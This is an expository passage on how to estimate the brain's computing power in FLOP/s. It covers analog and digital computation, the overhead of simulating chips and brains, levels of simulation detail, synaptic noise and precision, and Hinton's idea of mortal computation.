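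Maley (2022) argues in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* that the brain is probably an analog computer. Maley defines a computer as something that manipulates physical representations through a mechanism sensitive only to the property that does the representing. A digital machine could represent the number 86 by the binary digits 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0, while an analog machine could use a single element at 86 volts. Maley finds analog representation in the noctuid moth, whose ear sends more frequent spikes as sounds get louder. Depending on this frequency, the moth's neurons make it either steer away from a distant bat or dodge a close one.

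On this view, much of what neurons do isn't computation, so there is less to count. But if the brain's variables change continuously, the remaining computation doesn't divide naturally into steps we could count. Maley notes that some analog computers are discrete, so being analog doesn't by itself rule out steps. Analog computers also may not have separate algorithmic and implementation levels, in which case Marr's distinction can't help us choose what to count.

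Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, think that neural computation is neither digital nor analog, because a train of spikes can vary by degrees, like a continuous signal, but consists of separate spikes. They conclude that it is a distinct kind of computation and needs its own mathematics. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini says that its rules depend on features such as the frequency and timing of signals. Spikes can still be counted, but it is less clear how many operations each one represents. If only their frequency matters, ten spikes might carry a single value, and counting them as ten operations would be too many. If their exact timing matters, a count of spikes leaves out some of the computation.

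Other critics want to drop the idea of computation. They see the brain, body and surroundings as a dynamical system, whose variables continuously influence each other in ways that differential equations can describe. The philosopher Tim van Gelder compared cognition to the centrifugal governor of a steam engine. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which rise as it speeds up and close the valve that supplies its steam. This keeps the speed steady without anything calculating a correction. If thinking works like this, the brain performs no computational operations, and 10¹⁵ is only the rate at which spikes arrive at synapses. This possibility challenges the idea of "the operations a brain performs" more than any dispute between digital and analog does. Maley thinks the question is empirical, because brains wouldn't be computers if they turned out not to manipulate representations in the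 right way.

None of these positions alone undermines task-equivalent compute, which depends only on a machine's inputs and outputs. A digital controller with a speed sensor can do the governor's job, and we can ask how many FLOP/s the controller needs even though the governor performs none. Carlsmith assumes only that a computer with enough FLOP/s can do the brain's tasks, not that the brain does anything like a FLOP. Even Searle thinks it obvious that a digital computer could simulate the brain, as it can simulate the weather. To undermine task-equivalent compute, a critic would have to show that some of the brain's tasks are beyond any digital computer. This is a much stronger claim than that brains aren't computers, though some, including the physicist Roger Penrose, have argued for it.

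The disputes do matter for *estimating* task-equivalent compute from a count of synaptic operations. The estimate works only if a machine that reproduced those operations would also do the brain's tasks. If the tasks depend on chemistry or exact timing that the count leaves out, the estimate could be too low even if the count is accurate.

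## Does the cost of simulating a brain show how much it computes?

The computation needed to simulate a brain doesn't by itself show how much the brain computes, because it also depends on how detailed the simulation is and how efficient its code is. A simulation that can do a brain's tasks gives only an upper limit on the computation they require, and one that can't gives no limit of any kind. Digital chips can show how wrong such estimates can be, because we already know how fast the chips compute.

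### Simulating a chip one transistor at a time

The V100, which Carlsmith used to test definitions of the brain's FLOP/s, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Suppose someone found a V100, had no idea how it worked, and decided to allow one FLOP for each transistor at each tick. Carlsmith works out what they would get:

2 × 10¹⁰ transistors × 10⁹ ticks per second × 1 FLOP = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

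The chip's real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate of 2 × 10¹⁹ is 200,000 times too high. The transistor count and the clock speed are both right, but a single FLOP takes a great many transistors, and many of the others only store or move numbers. Simulating the physics inside each transistor would give an even higher figure. Carlsmith doesn't see how anyone could get from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 10¹⁴ without learning how the chip processes information.

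The Visual6502 project simulated a chip in this way. Its members photographed the 6502, traced its transistors and wires, and wrote a program that treats each transistor as a switch. Whenever an input changes, the program recalculates the circuit several times until it settles. The original chip ran at about a million ticks per second. According to the Visual6502 wiki, a C version of the simulator ran at about a thousand ticks per second, on a computer that was perhaps two million times faster than the 6502.

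The size of the overhead depends on how we measure it. In elapsed time, the simulation was a thousand times slower than the chip. Carlsmith puts the slow-down at about a million, because a computer with a clock of about 10⁹ ticks per second used a million of its own ticks for each tick of the chip it simulated. The wiki's guess about the computer's speed implies an overhead of about two billion.

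It also depended heavily on the software and hardware. The project's first browser version, which animated the 6502 as it ran, managed about one tick per second. Better code and faster browsers raised this to 250 for a version without the animation. Peter Monta, a contributor, then converted most of the circuit into logic gates and put it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. This version ran at the full million ticks per second, about a million times faster than the first, using about 50 of the FPGA's own ticks for each simulated one. It replaced the processor in a real Atari console running *Space Invaders*.

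Emulating the chip's instructions takes much less computation than simulating every transistor, but you can only write the emulator if you know that the chip has instructions.

### Could neuroscience find the instructions?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502 chip, which ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* for ten seconds each. They had the Visual6502 team's complete wiring diagram, and they could record all 3,510 transistors that the team had identified from photographs of the chip and disable any of them. No neuroscientist has this kind of access to a mammal's brain.

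Neuroscientists often learn about a brain area by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors, jamming them in the "on" position one at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, while 1,565 others made no difference and 186 each stopped only one game. Those 186 belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that have no special connection with any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

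Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, and found a few transistors whose spike rate depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel. They knew that the five they plotted had no direct role in setting that brightness. An algorithm that sorts cells by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type. A method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

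Jonas and Kording got better results when they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. But none of their methods led to the description that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then changes a register or a location in memory. You would need that description to write the emulator that takes little compute.

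The experiment used only a narrow range of the chip's functions, because the games started up but nobody played them. Jonas and Kording think the results would have been more meaningful if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that knowing in advance to look for adders would have helped. They also used classic methods taught to graduate students, and newer ones might do better. They warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. Still, the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, since it has one kind of component, behaves the same way every time, and is far smaller.

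*Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, an article on whether studying the brain's machinery is the best way to infer the processes that govern behaviour, calls the result sobering. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds a difficulty particular to brains. We may understand the single neuron reasonably well, but we don't know what the next larger modules are, or even whether the brain has a hierarchy like the chip's.

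Jonas and Kording had the chip's wiring and knew exactly what a transistor does, so they could build a working, though wasteful, simulation without understanding the chip. Nobody has the complete wiring of a human brain or an exact account of what each neuron does with its inputs, so a brain simulation might include far more detail than the brain's tasks require, or leave out something essential and fail. Carlsmith calls these errors "overkill" and "underkill", and warns that an estimate based on synapses and spikes could be either.

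When experts don't know how much detail the brain's tasks need, they often choose a default. Carlsmith found that some start from simple models that have had some success and want strong reasons before adding detail, while others start from the full biology and want strong reasons before removing any. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulated worm called OpenWorm, prefers to plan for the most demanding case while the question is open. Both defaults are sensible ways to run a research programme, but neither is evidence about how much detail is needed.

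### From groups of neurons to single molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap deals with the problem by giving a separate cost for each level of detail. These are five of their levels:

| Level | What the simulation reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | Activity averaged over time, for neurons or groups of them | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ |
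| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each small compartment of a neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolism | The same, with the concentrations of chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

The figures are very rough. Carlsmith points out that the one for a spiking network doesn't seem to follow from the roadmap's usual method, which should give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10¹⁵ synapses × 10 FLOPs per synapse × 1,000 time steps a second). The uncertainty is much greater at the bottom of the table. Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for single molecules is 25 trillion times higher, so the two estimates evidently describe very different kinds of molecular simulation.

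Nothing in the table tells us which level is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom took an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, and most of those present seemed to expect the answer to lie between a spiking network and metabolism. That leaves a factor of ten million, and people who attend such a workshop are hardly a random sample of neuroscientists. (Some popular models average over groups of neurons, so even a spiking network could be overkill.)

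The most detailed brain simulations are also far beyond what anyone can run. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations that track individual atoms usually cover nanoseconds or less, and a few microseconds at best, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. They consider it unrealistic for now to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect atomic simulations to help indirectly, by supplying measurements for simpler models.

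### Counting the operations in a model

Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates in 2025 by counting the arithmetic operations in specific models of neurons and synapses, then multiplying by the number of each in the brain. The simplest neuron model they consider, "leaky integrate-and-fire", adds up incoming current, lets the voltage drift back towards its resting value, and fires and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. This takes 4 to 40 FLOPs per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates how the sodium and potassium channels open and close, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

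For 86 billion neurons, the simple model needs between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If we split each neuron into five compartments and allow 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond for each compartment, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This covers only the neurons, and the synapses often need more computation. A conventional simulation updates every synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that means 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ updates a second, each taking at least one FLOP.

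Most of those updates are for synapses that have received no spike. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which is usually estimated to happen 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second across the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this lowers the total computation needed by a few orders of magnitude, even if the neurons still need constant updating. The reduction is smaller if the network is very active, because the program has to keep track of so many events. Both programs simulate the same model of the same brain, so the difference in computation comes entirely from how they are written.

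Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for all 70 million neurons. That estimate can't include updating every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. Even with only 1,000 synapses per neuron, that would take 10 million updates a second for each neuron, which is more than the 4 million FLOP/s at the top of their range. A single current GPU can perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but it doesn't have enough memory to hold the model.

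They say a conventional simulation of a human brain would need a very large cluster, but one no more powerful than xAI's Colossus. The first 100,000 GPUs in Colossus could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If we simply scale up the mouse figure by the number of neurons, we get about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This thousandfold gap is a fair indication of how much the answer depends on the model and the program, even before we consider whether the model would work.

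The computing power needed to simulate a brain might not show how much the brain computes. The more detailed of Zanichelli and colleagues' two scenarios uses five-compartment neurons and synapses that weaken or strengthen briefly with use. It leaves out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), the chemicals that adjust the behaviour of many neurons at once, and the long-term changes in synapses that store memories. A brain emulated this way could form no new lasting memories, so it couldn't spend a week reviewing a paper, one of Carlsmith's example tasks. The emulation might also need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain".

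### Large simulations and small animals

The largest simulations are on the scale of a brain, but they do not reproduce what the brain does. In 2024, Lu and colleagues used 14,000 GPUs to run a model on the scale of the human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues class such work as a test of feasibility that uses simplified biology, and say that emulation of mouse and human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

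In 2024, the Blue Brain Project released a far more detailed model of a much smaller piece of tissue, 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its neurons have many compartments, and its synapses have limited supplies of the chemicals they release. When the researchers injected current to imitate signals from moving whiskers, the simulated cortex responded much as living cortex does, to within milliseconds. This shows that the model can reproduce recorded neural activity, but not that it can reproduce a rat's behaviour.

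Even that match is hard to interpret. The researchers had no complete wiring diagram, so their program connected neurons whose branches came close together, then removed connections until the number was realistic. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result is realistic only in a statistical sense. Different settings for the neurons and synapses can also produce similar activity, so a good match doesn't show that the model has the right mechanism. If the mechanism is wrong, the computation used to run the model is what it takes to simulate a different circuit that behaves similarly in the conditions tested.

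Some of the computation in a brain simulation can have nothing to do with the brain. For an older human-scale simulation, Eugene Izhikevich didn't have enough memory to store the strengths of all the synapses, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes. Carlsmith reports that Izhikevich's program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which a real brain doesn't do because its synapses stay in place.

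The simulations that do reproduce behaviour are of much smaller animals. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. One GPU is more than enough to simulate them. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations, and Larson said that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. Simulations have since reproduced some basic behaviours by connecting the neurons to a simulated body in a simulated environment. Models of the whole fruit fly brain have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

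So a shortage of FLOP/s can't be what holds back simulations of the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main problem is a shortage of data. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly, or with which chemicals and receptors. A simulation without this information needs few FLOP/s but gets much of the worm's behaviour wrong, so it gives no reason to think that the worm itself needs little computation.

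Small animals also offer the best chance of finding out which level of detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting as much data as possible about the structure, activity and molecules of the same individual worms, fish and flies, and using it to discover which details an emulation needs. Carlsmith reports a similar suggestion from Larson. Once a detailed simulation of a simple nervous system works, it would set an upper limit on the complexity required, and researchers could remove details one at a time to see when it fails.

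They would need to agree on what counts as working. One existing test, ZAPBench, gives a model ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and scores its predictions for the next thirty. Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed judging behaviour instead, by whether a virtual animal can explore, learn and escape threats so well that we can't tell it from a real one. The choice of test affects what we can learn from the amount of computation a simulation uses. If a virtual fish passed the behavioural test, we would learn how much computation is enough to act like a fish, even if nothing inside it resembled a fish's brain. But we wouldn't learn which details of the real brain matter, so the result would be little help in choosing a level at which to simulate a human one.

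## How can analog, noisy signals be turned into a count of digital operations?

To turn the brain's signals into a count of digital operations, we have to decide what a computer should do when a spike reaches a synapse, how often, and how precisely. These decisions can change the total for the same brain by a factor of a thousand or more.

### One spike at one synapse

When a spike reaches the end of an axon, a program simulating the brain has to look up which synapses the axon feeds and how strong they are, which takes memory but no FLOPs.

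When a spike reaches the end of an axon, calcium flows in and may trigger the release of a vesicle, a tiny sac of chemical transmitter. Carlsmith cites a textbook range for the average chance of release at a single release site, from less than 10% at some axon endings to more than 90% at others. A program can imitate this by drawing a random number and comparing it with the synapse's release probability. The usual calculation counts every spike that arrives at a synapse, whether or not it triggers a release. If the release probability is 10%, nine in ten spikes have no further effect, so 10¹⁴ arrivals a second produce only 10¹³ releases.

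Many network models leave out the randomness and use the average effect of a spike. Carlsmith guesses that including it would take few extra FLOPs, because the number of vesicles released seems to follow a simple distribution that is cheap to sample. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he interviewed, thinks it is an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways. (Some random number generators use only a few integer operations, so a FLOP count would miss that work entirely.)

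If the vesicle does release its transmitter, channels open in the receiving cell and current flows until they close. The usual calculation counts all this as one addition, while the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counts it as 40 FLOPs. Carlsmith isn't sure what Sarpeshkar has in mind, but 40 would fit a 20-millisecond response simulated in one-millisecond steps, at two FLOPs per step.

The currents from all the active synapses flow together and change the cell's voltage. A program has to add the inputs one by one, but the one FLOP per spike already covers these additions. The program must also check whether the voltage has reached the threshold for firing. The number of operations this check takes per neuron doesn't depend on how many synapses the neuron has.

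### Events or time-steps

To simulate a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic updates a second. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond makes 10¹⁷. The first count depends only on the brain's spikes, but the programmer can make the second as large as they like by shortening the time step.

The event-driven program needn't be any less accurate. Suppose the effect of a spike fades exponentially with a time constant τ, and that its size just after the last spike was x. After a further time t, it is

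x · e^(−t/τ).

The program can store x and the time of the last spike, and do nothing until the next spike. Then it calculates the decay in a single step and adds the new weight. Updating x every millisecond between spikes would be no more accurate.

This works as long as there is a formula for what happens between spikes. It could fail if synapses change in complicated ways between spikes, as they might during learning. Carlsmith says his totals could then rise by a few orders of magnitude.

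Counting events also makes neurons a larger share of the total computation. If each event takes one FLOP, the synapses need at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A program that updates every neuron each millisecond needs at least 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to work out when the brain's neurons fire, even with the simplest neuron model that Zanichelli and colleagues considered. So even if the number of events is the right measure of what synapses do, it can leave out most of the FLOPs in a simulation. People often ignore the computation for neurons because there are at least a thousand times as many synapses.

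### How many bits is a noisy signal worth?

A voltage can vary continuously, so it might seem that a digital machine would need infinitely many digits to represent it. Noise removes this problem, because differences much smaller than the noise carry almost no information. For a signal with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, information theory gives the most that one sample can carry:

bits per sample = ½ log₂(1 + SNR),

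where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so an SNR of 100 means that the signal's amplitude is ten times the noise's. You can then distinguish about ten levels, which is 3.3 bits. Eight bits means 256 levels, and that takes an SNR of about 65,000.

The formula uses the ratio of signal power to noise power, which is easy to confuse with the ratio of their amplitudes. Carlsmith quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who doubts that quantities such as a neuron's voltage have a resolution better than 100 times the noise. Koch equates this to 6 to 7 bits. His 100 is a ratio of amplitudes, so the ratio of powers is 10,000, and the formula gives 6.6 bits, which agrees with his estimate. Putting 100 into the formula would give half as many bits.

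Published estimates for neural tissue differ a lot, partly because they describe different things:

| Quantity | Bits | SNR that corresponds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical signal in the brain, in a 2015 review | 0.5 to 1.7 | 1 to 10 |
| Strength of a synapse, minimum estimate by Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | about 675 |
| Neuron's voltage, estimate by Koch | 6 to 7 | about 4,000 to 16,000 |
| An 8-bit number | 8 | about 65,000 |

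The review is *Recent Development in Analog Computation* (2015). The first row treats the review's SNR as a ratio of powers. Carlsmith reports the estimate by Bartol and colleagues and others as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse.

The 4.7 bits describe how finely a synapse's strength is set, but a single spike conveys that strength much less precisely. Take a synapse with one release site that has the same effect every time it releases. If it releases with probability p, its average response is proportional to p and the variance to p(1 − p). If we treat the square of the average as the signal power, the SNR for one spike is p/(1 − p). This is 0.11 when p is 0.1, 1 when p is 0.5, and 9 when p is 0.9, so one spike carries between about 0.1 and 1.7 bits.

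### Averaging the noise away

Tissue can get a precise result from imprecise parts by using many of them. Suppose N units carry the same signal, each with independent noise. Adding their outputs multiplies the signal's amplitude by N, and therefore its power by N². The noise partly cancels, so its power grows only by a factor of N. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) therefore rises by a factor of N.

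This is an expensive way to gain precision. The number of bits grows with half the logarithm of the SNR, so each further bit takes about four times as many units. To get from 3.3 bits to 8, we would need to combine about 655 units. Averaging one unit over time works in the same way. The synapse with a release probability of 0.5 would need about 675 spikes to convey its strength to 4.7 bits. At one spike a second, that takes 11 minutes. (The exact figure means little, because all-or-nothing release isn't Gaussian noise, but hundreds of spikes is about right.)

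Averaging also works only if the noise is independent across units. If 1% of each unit's noise power is common to all of them, averaging any number of units raises the SNR at most a hundredfold, which adds a little over three bits.

Individual synapses can be more reliable, but this takes energy and material. A higher chance of releasing transmitter requires more calcium to enter the cell, and pumps must then remove it. Dividing the transmitter among many small vesicles makes the response more consistent but takes more membrane. Researchers have trained artificial networks with noisy synapses under a penalty for reliability. The networks became less accurate as the penalty rose, but did better when the noise could differ between synapses, with the least noise where errors would do the most harm. In these networks, and in recordings from living tissue, synapses that received more spikes tended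 to be less noisy. Averaging precision over all synapses may therefore underestimate the precision of a typical synaptic *event*, because more events happen at the reliable synapses.

All this fits the idea that the brain accepts noise to save energy, but De Schutter told Carlsmith that nobody has proved it. Carlsmith suspects that limited resources are a large part of the reason, because the brain can make a synapse reliable by adding release sites, and it does so where unreliability would be harmful.

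### Sarpeshkar's comparison of analog and digital

Raising precision increases the resources a digital machine needs much less than it does for an analog one. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (Cressman and Sarpeshkar, 2026) compares adding 16-bit numbers with adding 8-bit ones. A digital circuit needs about twice the resources, because it handles twice as many bits. An analog circuit limited by thermal noise needs (2⁸)², or 65,536, times the resources, because each of the eight extra bits multiplies the requirement by four, as before.

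At low precision, though, analog addition is very cheap. If two wires carrying currents meet, the current in the joined wire is the sum. A digital adder needs many transistors to do the same job. Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, weighed these advantages against each other and concluded that neither kind of computation makes the best use of resources. In outline, his cost curves for a given SNR are:

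- analog power ∝ SNR / (1 − SNR/SNRₘₐₓ)
- digital power ∝ log₂(1 + SNR)

The analog curve starts lower but rises much faster. It also has a ceiling, SNRₘₐₓ, because electronic devices have slow fluctuations, called 1/f noise, that more power doesn't remove. Only larger devices can raise the ceiling.

Where the curves cross depends only weakly on the technology. Because the energy an analog circuit needs quadruples with each bit, cutting that energy a thousandfold moves the crossing by only about five bits. *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021) finds that for the multiplications and additions in neural networks, analog circuits can be better than digital ones, typically below 8 bits. Most of the estimates for synapses and neurons are in that range.

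Sarpeshkar's preferred design is a hybrid that spreads the information over many wires, each with only moderate precision. Cressman and Sarpeshkar illustrate it with a device that has to detect when it has received more than 4,095 pulses:

- A digital counter uses twelve units, each of which stores one binary digit.
- An analog counter adds a little charge to one capacitor with each pulse, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. It has to distinguish 4,096 levels, so it needs a large capacitor and low-noise amplifiers.
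- A hybrid uses three capacitors with 16 levels each. When the first is full, it resets and sends one pulse to the second, which does the same for the third.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the hybrid can be the most efficient. Suppose a unit with b bits of precision uses 4ᵇ of some resource, plus a fixed 1,000 for its connections and resetting. One 12-bit unit then uses nearly 17 million, and twelve 1-bit units use about 12,000. Three 4-bit units use about 3,800, which is less than any other equal division of the twelve bits. A different fixed amount could change the best number of units.

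A neuron somewhat resembles one of the hybrid's capacitors, since it also adds up small currents, fires at a threshold and resets. Sarpeshkar concluded that the brain probably computes in a hybrid way, and that this is an important reason it can run on what he estimated to be 12 watts.

The pulse counters also show how little we can learn about a job from an operation count. By the 4,096th pulse, the digital counter's units have changed state about 8,200 times, the hybrid has added charge about 4,400 times, and the analog counter has added charge 4,096 times. All three have answered the same yes-or-no question, but the analog counter, which used the fewest operations, needs the most precise parts.

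### Where 3.6 × 10¹⁵ comes from

Sarpeshkar also made a much-cited estimate of the brain's speed. It goes back to his doctoral thesis, *Efficient precise computation with noisy components* (1997), and we can reconstruct it from the inputs that Carlsmith quotes. Sarpeshkar took 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses "in each cortex of the brain" and an average firing rate of 7.5 spikes per second, the middle of a range from 5 to 10. Assuming that "each cortex" means each half of the brain,

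2 × 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 7.5 spikes per second = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second.

Both inputs may be too high. In 2010 Sarpeshkar used the same 240 trillion synapses for the whole brain, which removes the factor of two. Lennie's energy calculation gave 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex, about a fiftieth of 7.5. Together, these changes lower the result nearly a hundredfold, to about 4 × 10¹³.

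Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate shows how much the number of FLOPs assumed per event can raise the total. He assumed 5 spikes per second, which gives 1.2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second. He then allowed about 50 FLOPs for each operation, mostly to follow the synaptic response over time, and reached a lower bound of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This is a lower bound only if a computer has to reproduce these responses in that way. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise these responses fairly easily or leave them out.

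The comparison of the power and parts used by analog and digital circuits doesn't depend on any of these totals. Analog addition uses less power and fewer parts, but that doesn't mean a simulation needs more FLOPs. If a thousand currents meet in a cell, a computer can add them with about a thousand FLOPs, however many transistors each FLOP takes.

Analog isn't always more efficient than digital, either. *Exploiting Inherent Error-Resiliency of Neuromorphic Computing to achieve Extreme Energy-Efficiency* (2018) makes this point by comparing a simple digital circuit with a simple analog one, each with two transistors. Analog is more efficient when the physics of a device replaces many transistors and the task can tolerate errors. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) points out that noise also builds up over a long calculation, and that the circuits that correct it may cancel out the savings. Spikes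 may help the brain here, because an all-or-nothing pulse can travel a long way without picking up small errors.

### Is one FLOP too much for a synaptic operation?

Noise is a reason to think that one FLOP is a generous substitute for a synaptic operation. An ordinary FLOP works on 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, while a single spike may convey less than one reliable bit. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate, which is still more precision than most estimates for brain tissue.

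The difference is huge for precise arithmetic. If each synaptic event has an SNR of 1, the brain would have to combine about 65,000 of them to get one result precise to 8 bits. With 10¹⁴ events a second, it could produce only about 1.5 billion such results a second.

But this isn't a good estimate of the compute needed for the brain's tasks, because those tasks may not need that precision. Murmann notes that artificial neural networks can often run with numbers of 4 bits or fewer, and that adding noise during training makes them more tolerant of errors. If a network works with noisy sums, a computer running it can use a lower-precision number format, but it still has to do roughly one addition per event.

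Learning may also need more precision than using what has been learned. Murmann says that training artificial networks tends to require at least 8-bit floating point numbers. Training makes many small changes to each weight, and a coarse format can round them away. It isn't clear whether synapses face the same problem, since brains may learn by different rules.

Noise reduces the number of FLOPs only if it lets us treat several events as one. If only the firing rate matters, a program could handle ten spikes with one multiplication and one addition, or 0.2 FLOPs per spike. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not in all. So one FLOP per event could be several times too high. The size of the overestimate depends more on how the brain encodes information than on the number of bits per spike.

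### Or too little?

A continuous signal can be described with a finite number of samples per second, just as a voltage can be described with a finite number of digits. If a signal contains no frequencies above f, 2f samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. A voltage with nothing above 100 hertz needs 200 samples a second, and at 3.3 bits each it carries at most 660 bits per second. This rebuts part of the argument some people make from continuous signals, that a FLOP is a poor substitute because tissue does things that no short piece of arithmetic can match.

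Dendrites smooth out fast changes in this way. *Neuronal Spike Generation Mechanism as an Oversampling, Noise-shaping A-to-D converter* explores the hypothesis that a neuron turns the smoothed sum of its inputs into spikes much as an electronic converter turns a continuous signal into digits. It notes that spike timing is about ten times more precise than the smoothed signal seems to require, as we'd expect if the neuron samples faster than the minimum rate.

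Very fine timing matters in some circuits. Barn owls, for example, use timing differences of less than a millisecond to locate sounds. But it's less likely to matter everywhere. Carlsmith describes a simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman in which changing one spike among millions completely reorganised the network's activity within half a second. Real brains keep working even though noise constantly shifts their spikes, so they probably don't depend on the exact time of each one.

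A more serious difficulty is that a signal can carry few bits but still take a lot of arithmetic to calculate. In a neuron, the effect of one input can depend on which others arrive nearby at about the same time. The cell's physics combines them without separate steps, but a program has to calculate the interactions, and nobody knows how much it can simplify them.

Carlsmith lists two attempts to predict the behaviour of detailed neuron models, and they suggest very different amounts of computation. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network with seven layers of 128 channels each to predict the spikes of a simulated neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, to the nearest millisecond. Deep network models of this kind take 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell, so a brain full of such neurons would take 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) modelled a neuron from layer 2/3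 by adding up the inputs and passing the total through one curve, and predicted the cell's voltage with more than 90% accuracy.

The two results aren't directly comparable. Predicting each spike to the millisecond is a different task from predicting a voltage, and the first group used random inputs while the second used inputs like those in a living brain. The large network may also use more computation than its task needs, in which case we can learn little about the neuron from its operation count. And both groups were predicting the behavior of simulated cells, which may leave out something important. Nobody can yet control or record all of a living neuron's synapses at once, so we can't check directly which result is closer to what a real cell does.

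## Does it matter that a brain has no separate software?

An operation count for a brain depends partly on what the brain has learned, whereas a chip's rated speed is the same whatever program it runs. The count is therefore not purely a hardware rating, though people often treat it as one. This makes it hard to say how powerful the brain's hardware is, but it doesn't stop an ordinary computer from doing the brain's tasks.

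### One instruction set, many machines

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez et al., 2026) describes an ordinary digital computer as having a fixed internal structure and solving problems by executing sequences of simple instructions. The instructions a processor can carry out make up its instruction set. A program specifies which of them to use, in what order, and what to do with the results. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) calls the instruction set the boundary between software and hardware. Two processors with the same instruction set can run the same program even if their circuits are completely different, which is why an FPGA could replace the 6502 processor in an Atari console.

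The fixed structure also gives the machine a peak speed that doesn't depend on its software. NVIDIA can calculate this speed for a GPU from its arithmetic circuits and its clock. This is still true when the GPU runs a trained neural network, because the network's weights are numbers in memory, and training changes those numbers but not the circuits. If you copy the weights to a second GPU, you have a second copy of the network.

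Being analog doesn't explain why the brain has no separate software, because an analog computer can have a program that someone can copy. To solve the equation dx/dt = −λx, Ulmann and colleagues feed the output of an integrator, a circuit that adds up its input over time, back into its input through a multiplier set to λ. The machine stores no instructions, but anyone with the wiring diagram can make the same connections on another machine.

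In a brain, learning changes the tissue that does the processing. Synaptic weights change, and Carlsmith notes that neurons also change how they respond to their inputs, and that new synapses and neurons grow while old ones die. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) goes further, arguing that biological computation, unlike any engineered system, consumes its own physical structure as it runs. This contrast is a little overstated, since flash memory also wears out slightly with each write. But engineers try to keep that wear from affecting the results, whereas a brain learns through its physical changes.

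### Hinton's mortal computers

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on a learning method called the forward-forward algorithm. Kleiner explains that Hinton was describing hardware whose connections and responses vary from one copy to the next in ways nobody has measured. A machine that learns to exploit these variations learns parameter values that are useful only in that machine, so the computation "dies with the hardware".

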